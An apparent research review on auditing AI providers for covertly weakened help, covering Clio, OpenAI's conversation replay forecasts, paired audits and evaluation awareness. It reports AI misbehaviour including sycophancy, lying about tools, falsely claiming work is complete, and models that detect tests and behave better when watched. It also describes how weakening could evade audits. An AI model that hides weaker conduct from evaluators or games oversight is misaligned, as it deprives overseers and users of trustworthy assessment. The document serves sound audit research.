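Tamkin and colleagues advise treating Clio's output as a source of leads that need checking. Models misread sarcasm and slang, a broad cluster name can hide an important subtopic, and Clio has no information on what users do after a conversation ends. Two of their warnings are especially relevant to weakened help. Clio is a poor tool for detecting rare events because it finds patterns only across many conversations. It also cannot prove that something is absent, so a provider could not clear itself by running Clio and finding nothing.

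### Studies of how Claude behaved

Anthropic's first large studies with Clio were about what people wanted from Claude. For example, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) matched conversations to a US government catalogue of occupational tasks. By 2026, researchers had also begun to study how well Claude did.

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, had Claude judge whether it had completed the user's task in each of about a million conversations from November 2025. Claude rated 67% as successful overall, 61% in a cluster of about 148,000 software development conversations and 78% in a cluster of about 26,000 conversations about managing everyday life. With clusters this large, chance accounts for half a point of error at most. CrowdStrike's estimates, based on 250 answers per configuration, were much less precise.

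The 17-point difference does not suggest that anyone weakened Claude's help with software. Software is harder, and Claude estimated that users could have managed 82% of software requests alone, compared with 96% of everyday ones. The ratings are also rough. The researchers tested them against a human's judgement on a small set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, and describe them only as directionally accurate. In these tests, a simple question about success matched the human ratings better than a detailed one did.

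In a later edition, published in March, Anthropic (2026) reported that more experienced users were more likely to get successful answers. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the gap between newer users and those with at least six months' experience remained after the researchers adjusted for task, model, country and type of use. This is probably because people learn to ask better questions, but an auditor could make the same comparison between any two groups they suspected a provider of treating differently. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled often enough to follow usage hour by hour. Hourly data with a rating of success might show whether answers get worse when the service is busy, as they would if a provider quietly switched to a smaller model.

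*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) is the most thorough published study of a fault in Claude's behaviour. The researchers started with a million conversations, kept about 639,000 from different users, and used a classifier to find about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Another classifier judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised the user more than was warranted. Among other signs, it checked whether Claude kept to its position when challenged. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships, 38% of those about spirituality, and 18% of those in which users pushed back.

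An auditor writing test prompts might well have tried relationships, but probably not spirituality. Anthropic still decided to work on relationships first, because there were more conversations about them, and so more sycophantic answers in total. It could only have learned this from real traffic. It then wrote synthetic conversations based on the patterns it had found and used them to train later models.

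User satisfaction is a less reliable guide to whether help has been weakened. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used automated classifiers to search almost 1.5 million interactions from one week of December 2025 for cases in which Claude undermined people's ability to decide for themselves. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* (2026) reports that the people affected at first rated these conversations positively. Someone who receives a fluent but deliberately mediocre answer may be just as satisfied.

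In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) announced in August, outside research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR designed their own studies. Anthropic ran the system for them and returned aggregate results. Oxford's early results link Claude's behaviour to users' reactions. For example, users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed.

The Stanford study, by Shao and colleagues, comes closest to what an auditor of weakened help would need. They had Claude look for friction, defined as anything that slowed the user's progress, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. They traced the friction to the model alone in 38.6% of those conversations, mostly because of limits on its ability or made-up information, to the user in 19.4%, usually for giving too little detail, and to both in 42%. Users responded by directly correcting the misunderstanding or supplying missing material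 in about half of the conversations with friction, and by rephrasing the request in 22.3%. An auditor can break down all of these results by topic.

The analyst in this study would have seen Maria's two failed attempts, at least as part of a total. But the question about the source of friction gives the model four examples of problems on the AI's side: missing context, made-up information, a misread request and a capability limit. If a provider had deliberately weakened the code, the model would most naturally have labelled the problem a capability limit.

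### Facets that would bear on weakened help

An auditor could look for weakened help with an existing system, but would need new questions whose answers they could compare across topics, groups of users and dates. The table lists some possible questions.

| Facet | Question about each conversation | Nearest published measure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Did the answer leave out any part of the request? | Task success, in Appel and colleagues |
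| Correctness | Is there evidence that the answer was wrong, such as an error message from the user's computer? | Friction from made-up information, in Shao and colleagues |
| Effort | Did the assistant give general advice where the user needed specifics, or stop before the work was finished? | None |
| Retries | How many times did the user ask for the same thing again? | Rephrased requests, in Shao and colleagues |
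| Complaints | Did the user object to the quality of the answer? | User pushback, in Anthropic's study of personal guidance |

Asking whether the assistant refused or displayed a notice would also help separate open restrictions from covert ones. Retries and complaints depend on the user noticing a problem, while the facets for completeness, correctness and effort depend on the model that reads the conversation. An auditor would want both kinds of evidence, since the user and the model can each miss flaws that the other catches.

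The questions would need careful wording, because Anthropic warns that Claude, if asked what went wrong in a conversation, will find something, however small. Asking "How did the assistant hold back?" would therefore produce apparent evidence of holding back in every conversation. Each question needs to allow an answer such as "nothing notable" or "cannot tell". For measuring how common something is, Anthropic also recommends fixed categories over free descriptions, because Clio can group the same conversations differently each time it runs and its cluster names tend to exaggerate problems.

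Even careful researchers get the wording wrong at first. Shao and colleagues tested each of their facets on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and the model's answers initially matched their own only 56% of the time. They revised the questions until all the answers matched, but they used the same ten conversations, so the final score does not measure how well the questions work on new ones. Anthropic withdrew one of the Oxford group's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading results. Anthropic concedes that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

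Comparing topics is essential because rare weakening is too small to see in an overall average. Suppose a provider weakens 300 conversations in a million, the rate Anthropic estimated for Fable 5, and all of them fall within a single topic of 1,000 conversations. Suppose also that the model marks 20% of ordinary answers as incomplete and 50% of weakened ones. The weakening produces 90 extra incomplete answers. These raise the rate of incomplete answers across the whole million by 0.009 percentage points, too little to notice. Within the topic, they raise it from 20% to 29%, an increase about seven times the usual variation from chance.

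A topic might score badly just because it is difficult, so the auditor should also compare its scores over time. METR's study already makes a similar comparison for productivity, with a sample that spans the release of a new Claude model. The auditor can also compare groups of users. The 2024 version of Clio did not support analysis by geography, but Shao and colleagues could break down their results by country. Appel and colleagues had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's messages. An auditor could use such estimates to check whether people who write more simply get less complete answers to equally hard questions.

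As of December 2026, no published study has used Clio or its successor to look for deliberately weakened help, so the proposal is untested. Nobody has shown that a model reading a transcript can recognise a weakened answer when the user did not. Anthropic is unusually well placed to test this, because it should be able to identify the requests that its silent Fable 5 safeguard affected, if it still holds the records, and could check whether these facets would have flagged them.

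## The case for replaying real conversations

A replay cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and has a model write a new answer. The request came from a user, so no auditor had to think of it, but the auditor still decides which model answers, how many times, and whether to change a detail of the request first. Replay should therefore combine the realism of real traffic with much of the control of a test.

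Maria, the invented engineer from the Clio example, asked for faster code to pass data between 64 processors and got code that was no faster. Her record doesn't show whether Claude could have done better. Suppose an auditor sends her first message to the same model 20 more times and gets much faster code in 15 of the answers. The model can evidently do better, but Maria may just have been unlucky, since the other five answers also contained slow code. If nearly all 400 users in her cluster got slow code the first time and most of their replays produced fast code, luck would not explain the difference.

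### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI published the most developed version of replay, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Its purpose is to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives them the prefix, and delete the rest.
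2. The new model writes the next answer to each prefix, in an environment that resembles the live product.
3. An automated auditor searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list of categories, settle the grading instructions for each category, and have a model count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

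The paper writes a forecast as r_c(X → Y), where c is a category of misbehaviour, X is the model that writes the new answers, and Y is the model whose users supplied the prefixes. The arrow points from the new model to the old one, which makes it easy to read backwards. For example, r_c(5.4 → 5.2) is the share of answers that fall into category c when GPT-5.4 responds to conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. The rate in actual use has no arrow, and r_c(5.4) is the share among GPT-5.4's answers to its own users. The method works to the extent that r_c(5.4 → 5.2) is close to r_c(5.4).

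A replay produces only one new answer per conversation, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted or whether the model's help would have got worse over the next ten messages. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. That is reassuring about the misbehaviour they tracked, but their categories did not include help that gets worse over a long session.

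### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spanning the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven concern harmful content, such as extremism or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others concern dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing web search results.

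The first test was whether replay could predict if a problem would become more or less common. The comparison was with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover nine of the content categories. Across three model changes, the real rate in one of these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the models had given no unsafe answers to these prompts, so the results could not show a change.

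*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in the forecast rates. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

However, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, replay was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows six categories, with rates per 100,000 answers. Each error is the factor by which the forecast missed, so 1.0 would be perfect.

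| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error of replay | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
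| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The average score depends on how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. If K of N answers fall into a category and the forecast rate is p, the penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Common kinds of misbehaviour affect this score most. Replay's good result on lying about tools almost exactly offset its poor result on fabricated facts, and nearly all of its remaining deficit came from calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues had first entered the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which favoured replay. After they corrected the error, replay came out worse in the comparison.

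Replay did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories that moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that moved less. This is the more useful pattern for a company deciding whether to release a model, because a company that assumes no change can never foresee a new problem. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so the company has to treat all 20 forecasts with the same caution.

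The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the replay environment and registered new ones on 20 April, when people were already using the model. They did not look at the real rates until the next day, so they made the published forecasts without knowing the outcome, though some came after the release.

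The evidence that replay can find unexpected problems comes from one fairly common habit called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. The habit appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated auditor would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using replay then. No other significant new misbehaviour turned up in ChatGPT traffic over the period. Replay's worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. It predicted a rate of 1.7 in 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2 in 100,000, about 21 times higher.

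### Errors from the replay environment

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model for different things, or because the replay environment differs from the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 after its release. The ratio of forecast to reality then splits in two:

r_c(5.4 → 5.2) / r_c(5.4) = [r_c(5.4 → 5.2) / r_c(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r_c(5.4 → 5.4) / r_c(5.4)]

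The terms in the left-hand bracket share the same model and environment and differ only in their prefixes. The right-hand bracket compares GPT-5.4 with itself on its own users' requests, so only the environment differs, apart from chance. The two errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. A company can correct errors like these more easily than it can predict what users will ask next.

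Conversations in which the model uses tools are harder to replay. When a model works as an agent, it may search the web, edit files and run programs hundreds of times in one session, and each result affects what it does next. A replay a month later can't easily recreate the files and websites as they were. The company also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

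OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. Left to invent results, it is not very convincing, so the researchers gave it four kinds of help:

- It can read the original session, and return the same result if the new model runs the same command.
- It has a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it can run many commands for real.
- It can look up how tools responded to similar requests in other sessions.
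- It can read from network services but not change anything on them.

They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, its coding agent. They gave GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra help, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

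An auditor looking for weakened help needs this realism. If Maria's assistant ran a speed test and the simulated tool wrongly reported that the code was fast, the assistant would stop improving it, and she would get slow code that nobody had weakened. The problem is also likely to return. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment*, a later account of its testing methods, that newer models are getting better at spotting inconsistent tool results, which can influence how they behave.

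### Replaying public conversations

Only the provider has recent private conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access in return for letting the collectors publish their chats. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Replaying WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do worse in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

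This result is surprisingly good for such old material. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that about two thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and that 3% consisted only of a greeting. The errors were much larger in six categories that often involve tools or long tasks. Two of these, concealing uncertainty and claiming that unfinished work is complete, are close to what an auditor of weakened help would look for. Outsiders also usually lack access to a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error in the misconduct categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

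Public conversations let outsiders compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models with invented conversations. The two methods ranked these models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both scores may mostly reflect how good each model is in general, so the correlation doesn't show that synthetic probes and replay are interchangeable. A model could rank well on both and still give worse help to a small group of users.

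### Whether OpenAI's categories cover weakened help

None of the 20 categories covers deliberate underperformance, but three come close. A model that asks for needless confirmation is avoiding the work, one that falsely claims to have finished is hiding a shortfall, and one that conceals uncertainty may be presenting an incomplete answer as complete. Maria's slow code would fit none of the three if the assistant had asked no needless questions, done everything she listed and made no false claim about the code's speed.

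OpenAI says the method could track any property of a model's behaviour in use, so OpenAI could add a category for weakened help. Weakened help would be common enough to measure at the rate Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's silent safeguard. That rate was 0.03% of traffic, which would be 60 in 200,000 if traffic were counted in messages, and OpenAI does not expect to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

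The grader would still judge each answer on its own, without a full-strength answer to compare it with. For the misconduct categories, OpenAI's graders also read the model's private reasoning, which might reveal that the model plans to hold back. Reading the reasoning would help less against a steering vector, which can weaken answers without the model planning to give worse help or mentioning the change.

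Forecasting errors would also be a problem. Replay's forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would conceal uncertainty was too high by 92 in 100,000, about three times the rate of 30 in 100,000 that Anthropic gave for Fable 5. An auditor comparing a forecast with the live rate could easily miss a safeguard that operated at Anthropic's rate, or suspect one that did not exist.

### Changing one detail in a real conversation

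Turning the replay into a paired audit reduces both difficulties. The auditor takes a real prefix, makes a copy with one detail changed, and has the same model answer both. In Maria's case, the copy might say that the processors are running a weather simulation instead of training a language model. A blind grader then scores the answers, and the auditor calculates the gap between their scores, as with invented prompts.

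The auditor should generate both answers anew in the same replay environment, so that most of its faults affect them equally and cancel out in the comparison. Comparing a new answer about the weather with the one Maria originally received would mix the effect of the changed detail with the effects of every difference between the replay environment and the live product.

Real traffic would also improve the sample. Replaying the 400 conversations in Maria's cluster would give 400 answers per arm, close to the 410 needed to detect a gap as large as the one CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek. Each conversation would be a different task, unlike CrowdStrike's repeated runs.

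OpenAI ran a large paired replay two years before Deployment Simulation. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) investigated whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. They collected 1.1 million opening messages from real chats, covering 66 common tasks such as debugging code or writing a cover letter. Six OpenAI models answered the unchanged messages again with different names attached, chosen to suggest a man or a woman and one of four racial or ethnic groups. The models received each name through a user profile or through Memory, the feature that carries facts about a user from one chat to the next.

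The study used only opening messages because a changed answer might have led the user to say something different next. If the auditor changes a detail halfway through a long conversation, the earlier answers still respond to the original version. A topic is much harder to change than a name in a profile. After ten messages about language models, for example, a sudden mention of the weather will not make sense. The auditor can edit every earlier mention of the topic, which makes the conversation less real, or use only opening messages and give up the long sessions.

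GPT-4o graded the answers. When Eloundou and colleagues told it which group had received each answer, it called nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, even when they swapped the labels. They solved this by hiding the labels and having it decide which group would stereotypically get each answer. To remove chance differences, they took the share of pairs that fit a stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor, and subtracted the share that reversed it. Housing tests use a similar net measure.

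By this measure, fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs for random chats showed a harmful gender stereotype, though the rate exceeded 2% when the oldest model was asked to write a story. The grader also scored the answers to random chats on nine aspects of quality, including accuracy and completeness. The scores for GPT-4o mini, then OpenAI's most widely used model, did not differ significantly by gender or race.

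In a further analysis, the researchers had GPT-4o suggest ways in which pairs of answers differed, then check each suggestion on 100,000 prompts. It labelled the answer given to the user with the woman's name as simplifying implementation details in 51.2% of pairs and as offering generic solutions in 50.5%, where 50% would mean no difference. These habits are relevant to an auditor looking for weakened help, and the overall quality scores had not revealed them. But the differences are tiny, and GPT-4o's judgements of simple language agreed only moderately with people's. Eloundou and colleagues treat this part of the work as a proof of concept.

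Comparing pairs of messages that differ only in the user's name also misses differences that come from the users. People in different groups write in different styles and ask about different things, and changing the name changes neither. If a model gives worse answers to clumsy English, it will do so equally for both messages in the pair.

### The limit set by the serving stack

The name study also showed that how a detail reaches the model can matter as much as the detail itself. Across the 66 tasks, GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful stereotypes was about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from the user profile. Outside researchers can imitate the profile through OpenAI's API, but Eloundou and colleagues say the API cannot perfectly reproduce Memory. An outsider repeating the study through the API would therefore have measured the smaller effect.

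Like any other test of a bare model, a replay could completely miss weakening that the provider adds. If an auditor had replayed Maria's message and the weather version on a bare copy of Fable 5 in June 2026, both answers would have been at full strength. The auditor would have found no gap, even though customers were still getting worse code.

A replay can detect weakening added by the provider only if it goes through the same serving stack as a customer's request. OpenAI tries to do this. Sheahan and Carroll ran their WildChat replays of OpenAI's models with the same full set of safety components as the live traffic used for comparison. Even then, a replay may lack something that sets off a safeguard. OpenAI removes account identifiers and personal information from conversations before replaying them, so a component that singled out certain customers might no longer be triggered.

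A provider can run the model with and without the stack, so it could replay each prefix both ways. This would supply the full-strength answer missing from the conversation record. Anthropic could have done this with the requests that Fable 5's safeguard flagged, to measure how much worse the safeguard made the answers.

Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared the results with its live traffic. They were looking for faults in their replay software, so they treated every difference as an error in the environment. But if the live product had included a component that made answers worse, and the replay had left it out, its effect would also have appeared as a difference. The error was around 21-fold in one category, so nobody could have detected a hidden safeguard from these figures. As the replay environment improves, an unexplained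 difference from live traffic will become better evidence that the provider has added something.

An outsider can't switch the stack off, but can send public conversations through the live product. The API makes this easy because it accepts earlier turns, including the assistant's answers. But it may not have the same system prompt or safeguards as the app, and the app's chat window accepts only the user's messages. An outsider testing what app users receive is therefore mostly limited to opening messages, as Eloundou and colleagues were for a different reason.

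## Do models recognise audit prompts, and does that hide weakened help?

The broadest objection to synthetic probes is that a model may recognise them as tests and respond without weakening its help. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. Evaluators already treat it as a serious problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions one evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

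Recognition hides weakened help from a paired audit only if three conditions hold:

1. The model recognises the prompt as a test.
2. It answers differently as a result.
3. The change makes the gap between the two halves of the pair smaller.

Much of the published evidence covers only whether models recognise tests, but recognition hides weakened help only if the model also changes its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

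### How recognition would shrink the gap

The two prompts in a pair go to the model in separate conversations, so it cannot compare them. It can recognise the test only from something within a single prompt.

Suppose a model writes worse code for customers in Tibet but gives full help whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the prompts that mention Tibet, only the remaining 1 − r produce weakened answers, and the audit finds

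observed gap = (1 − r) × true gap

Recognising the audit prompts that do not mention Tibet does not change the help the model gives, because it answers those prompts in full anyway. The table starts from the 8.2-point gap that CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1 and uses the same sample-size formula as before.

| Share recognised (r) | Observed gap | Answers needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.2 points | about 410 |
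| 5% | 7.8 points | about 460 |
| 50% | 4.1 points | about 1,550 |
| 90% | 0.82 points | about 36,000 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

A recognition rate of 5% hardly matters, but at 90% the auditor needs almost 90 times as many answers as with no recognition, and few outsiders could afford to collect and grade that many.

A model that suspects a test might also become more careful with everything. This leaves the measured gap unchanged only if the model is equally suspicious of both halves of the audit, so that both improve by the same amount. Suppose suspicion raises the share of secure code by 10 points, and the model suspects a test in half of the Tibet prompts but only a fifth of the others. The Tibet answers improve by 5 points and the others by 2, which hides 3 points of the gap. If the two rates were reversed, the audit would report a 3-point gap in a model that treats both customers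 alike. An auditor therefore needs to measure recognition separately in each half.

Recognising an audit prompt can even widen a gap in the quality of help. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that some models misbehave in tests because they are trying to please the researchers. Such a model might write bad code for Tibet only because it had guessed what the auditor was looking for.

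A provider can weaken answers whether or not the model suspects a test, for example by applying a steering vector when a content classifier flags a request about training language models. The effect of a hidden instruction is less certain, because the model might follow it less faithfully when it suspects a test. A provider could also program its system to exempt from the weakening any accounts that it knows belong to auditors, or that send hundreds of near-identical requests. More realistic prompts would not get around such exemptions, but spreading the prompts over many ordinary accounts might.

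### How often models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues, who developed OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, compared GPT-5.2 conversations from real traffic, replays and traditional tests on three measures of evaluation awareness.

- For detection when asked, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation and decided whether it was a test or real use.
- For stated awareness, a monitor searched the model's private reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment.
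- For "metagaming", another monitor searched the reasoning for thoughts about the oversight process, such as how a grader would judge the answer.

| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays of real traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
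| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detection figures measure whether a model can identify a test when asked, so they are weaker evidence against synthetic probes than they appear. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every conversation as a test, yet it rarely reasoned about how anyone would judge it. The zeros for stated awareness are less informative, because that monitor looked for awareness of alignment tests and these tests measured ability. The share of prompts that a model recognises while answering probably lies between the rate at which it mentions a test unprompted and the rate at which it detects one when asked. For some kinds of test, that range runs from nearly 0 to nearly 100%.

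The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Williams and colleagues also found that the real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. An auditor can avoid cues like these.

Other collections of tests are harder to spot. Li and colleagues assembled 746 transcripts from tests and real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. By the same measure, OpenAI's detector would score about 0.97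 or higher on each kind of test in the table.

Li and colleagues also found that the model that wrote a conversation affects how real it looks. All the judges rated coding sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most lifelike, and differences between model families remained even after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages. This could be a problem for outsiders who replay long public ChatGPT conversations through another company's model. Replaying only the opening messages avoids the problem because they contain no earlier answers.

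Counting a model's unprompted remarks about being tested has become a less reliable way to measure whether it recognises tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it might be being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that recognition was declining.

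Researchers have tried to get round this by reading a model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues found that this activity distinguishes tests from real use in all six open-weight models they studied, but has almost no relation to which prompts make a model say it is in a test. To find out whether such readings can be trusted, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of tools for reading the model's internal activity, but none could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

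The sign roughly shows which formats make the model suspect a test. The trained model printed it for 99.7% of multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, but for only 2.8% of IFEval, a set of open-ended writing instructions, and 14.8% of real conversations from WildChat. The sign misses some cases. It appeared in 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, although the original model had remarked on the purpose of the test in 14% of a sample. The figures still suggest that an auditor should prefer open-ended requests to exam questions.

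### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

A coding job can look like a test because nobody would plausibly ask for it, or because the files and tool results look fake. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) calls these task-driven and environment-driven awareness and describes a way to separate them.

The researchers took records of their own institute's everyday work with Claude Code and had a model summarise the task in each. They then gave the same tasks to the models they were testing, in a simulated environment that copied Claude Code's tools and system prompt. Because the real and simulated sessions involved the same kinds of task, a model could identify the simulation only from differences in the environment. When asked which of two sessions was the test, most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5,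 was right 62% of the time.

The institute used the same environment for scenarios that gave a model the chance to sabotage AI safety research. All the models found these more test-like than real sessions. The preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The corresponding figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. The researchers found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when confident it wouldn't be caught.

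This is fairly good news for paired audits. An auditor testing whether an assistant weakens its help with ordinary programming can use ordinary programming tasks, and if the surroundings are realistic, current models may be unable to tell the audit from real use. The detail added to create the pair could still arouse suspicion. For example, an unexplained mention of Falun Gong might make an ordinary request to debug a payroll program look unusual.

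Writing style can also reveal an audit. Baek and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, and one in the style of an ordinary user. They attached these to programming questions and asked several models whether they were in a test. The AI-researcher style raised the share of "test" answers by 13 to 27 points. Even when told in the system prompt that they were talking to real users, the models reported a test in 15 to 55% of cases. In another experiment, versions of three models that reason before answering reported a test more often than versions that do not, by about 9 to 31 points. Most people who write audits are researchers, so they would do well to borrow their wording from real users.

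No published study appears to have asked models whether each half of an ordinary-looking matched pair was a test and reported the two rates. The closest evidence is in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which used sets of nearly identical prompts to investigate whether models' own values distort their answers. In one task, the user asks how many spots all living giraffes have in total and mentions a bet with a friend. One version says that an estimate above a certain threshold will send a donation to a good cause, and the other says that an estimate below it will. Most models leaned towards whichever answer helped the good cause, and Claude models often insisted that they were giving an honest estimate.

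Most of these models rarely mentioned a test in their reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate was 5.1% in the full reasoning and 2.6% in the summaries that outsiders normally see. Kimi and Qwen, two Chinese model families, mentioned a test much more often. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports similar rates for prompts with a cue about someone's preferences. On 11 of 15 models, the rate stayed below 5% wherever the cue appeared. Neither set of rates can simply replace r in the formula, because both include only awareness that the models wrote down, and because a bet about giraffe spots is unlike an ordinary request.

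### Whether recognition changes the answers

Betley and colleagues also reran the giraffe task and others like it with a sentence at the start of the prompt telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test its behaviour. The bias shrank for almost every model. It nearly vanished for Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This is the best evidence so far that awareness of a test can close the gap in a paired audit. It concerns biased estimates rather than poor help, though in an exploratory experiment in the same paper, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The announcement may also have reminded the models to be careful. In another of the paper's tasks, asking Claude Code to rate answers fairly removed its bias.

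The result also gives auditors some reassurance, because the announcement should have changed little if the models had already been treating the original prompts as tests. An auditor who finds a gap can run the same check by announcing the test and measuring again. A smaller gap would suggest that the model had not been treating most of the original prompts as tests. The check is less useful when there was no gap to begin with, because a model that recognises every prompt as a test and a model that never weakens its help would both behave the same after the announcement as before it.

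Other experiments, several of them summarised by Donnelly and colleagues, give conflicting results on how much recognition matters. Schoen and colleagues edited models' reasoning to insert or delete thoughts about being tested, and this changed how often the models took covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mention a test often behave more safely. But when Knecht and colleagues made the same kind of edits to the reasoning of open-weight models, the answers changed little or not at all.

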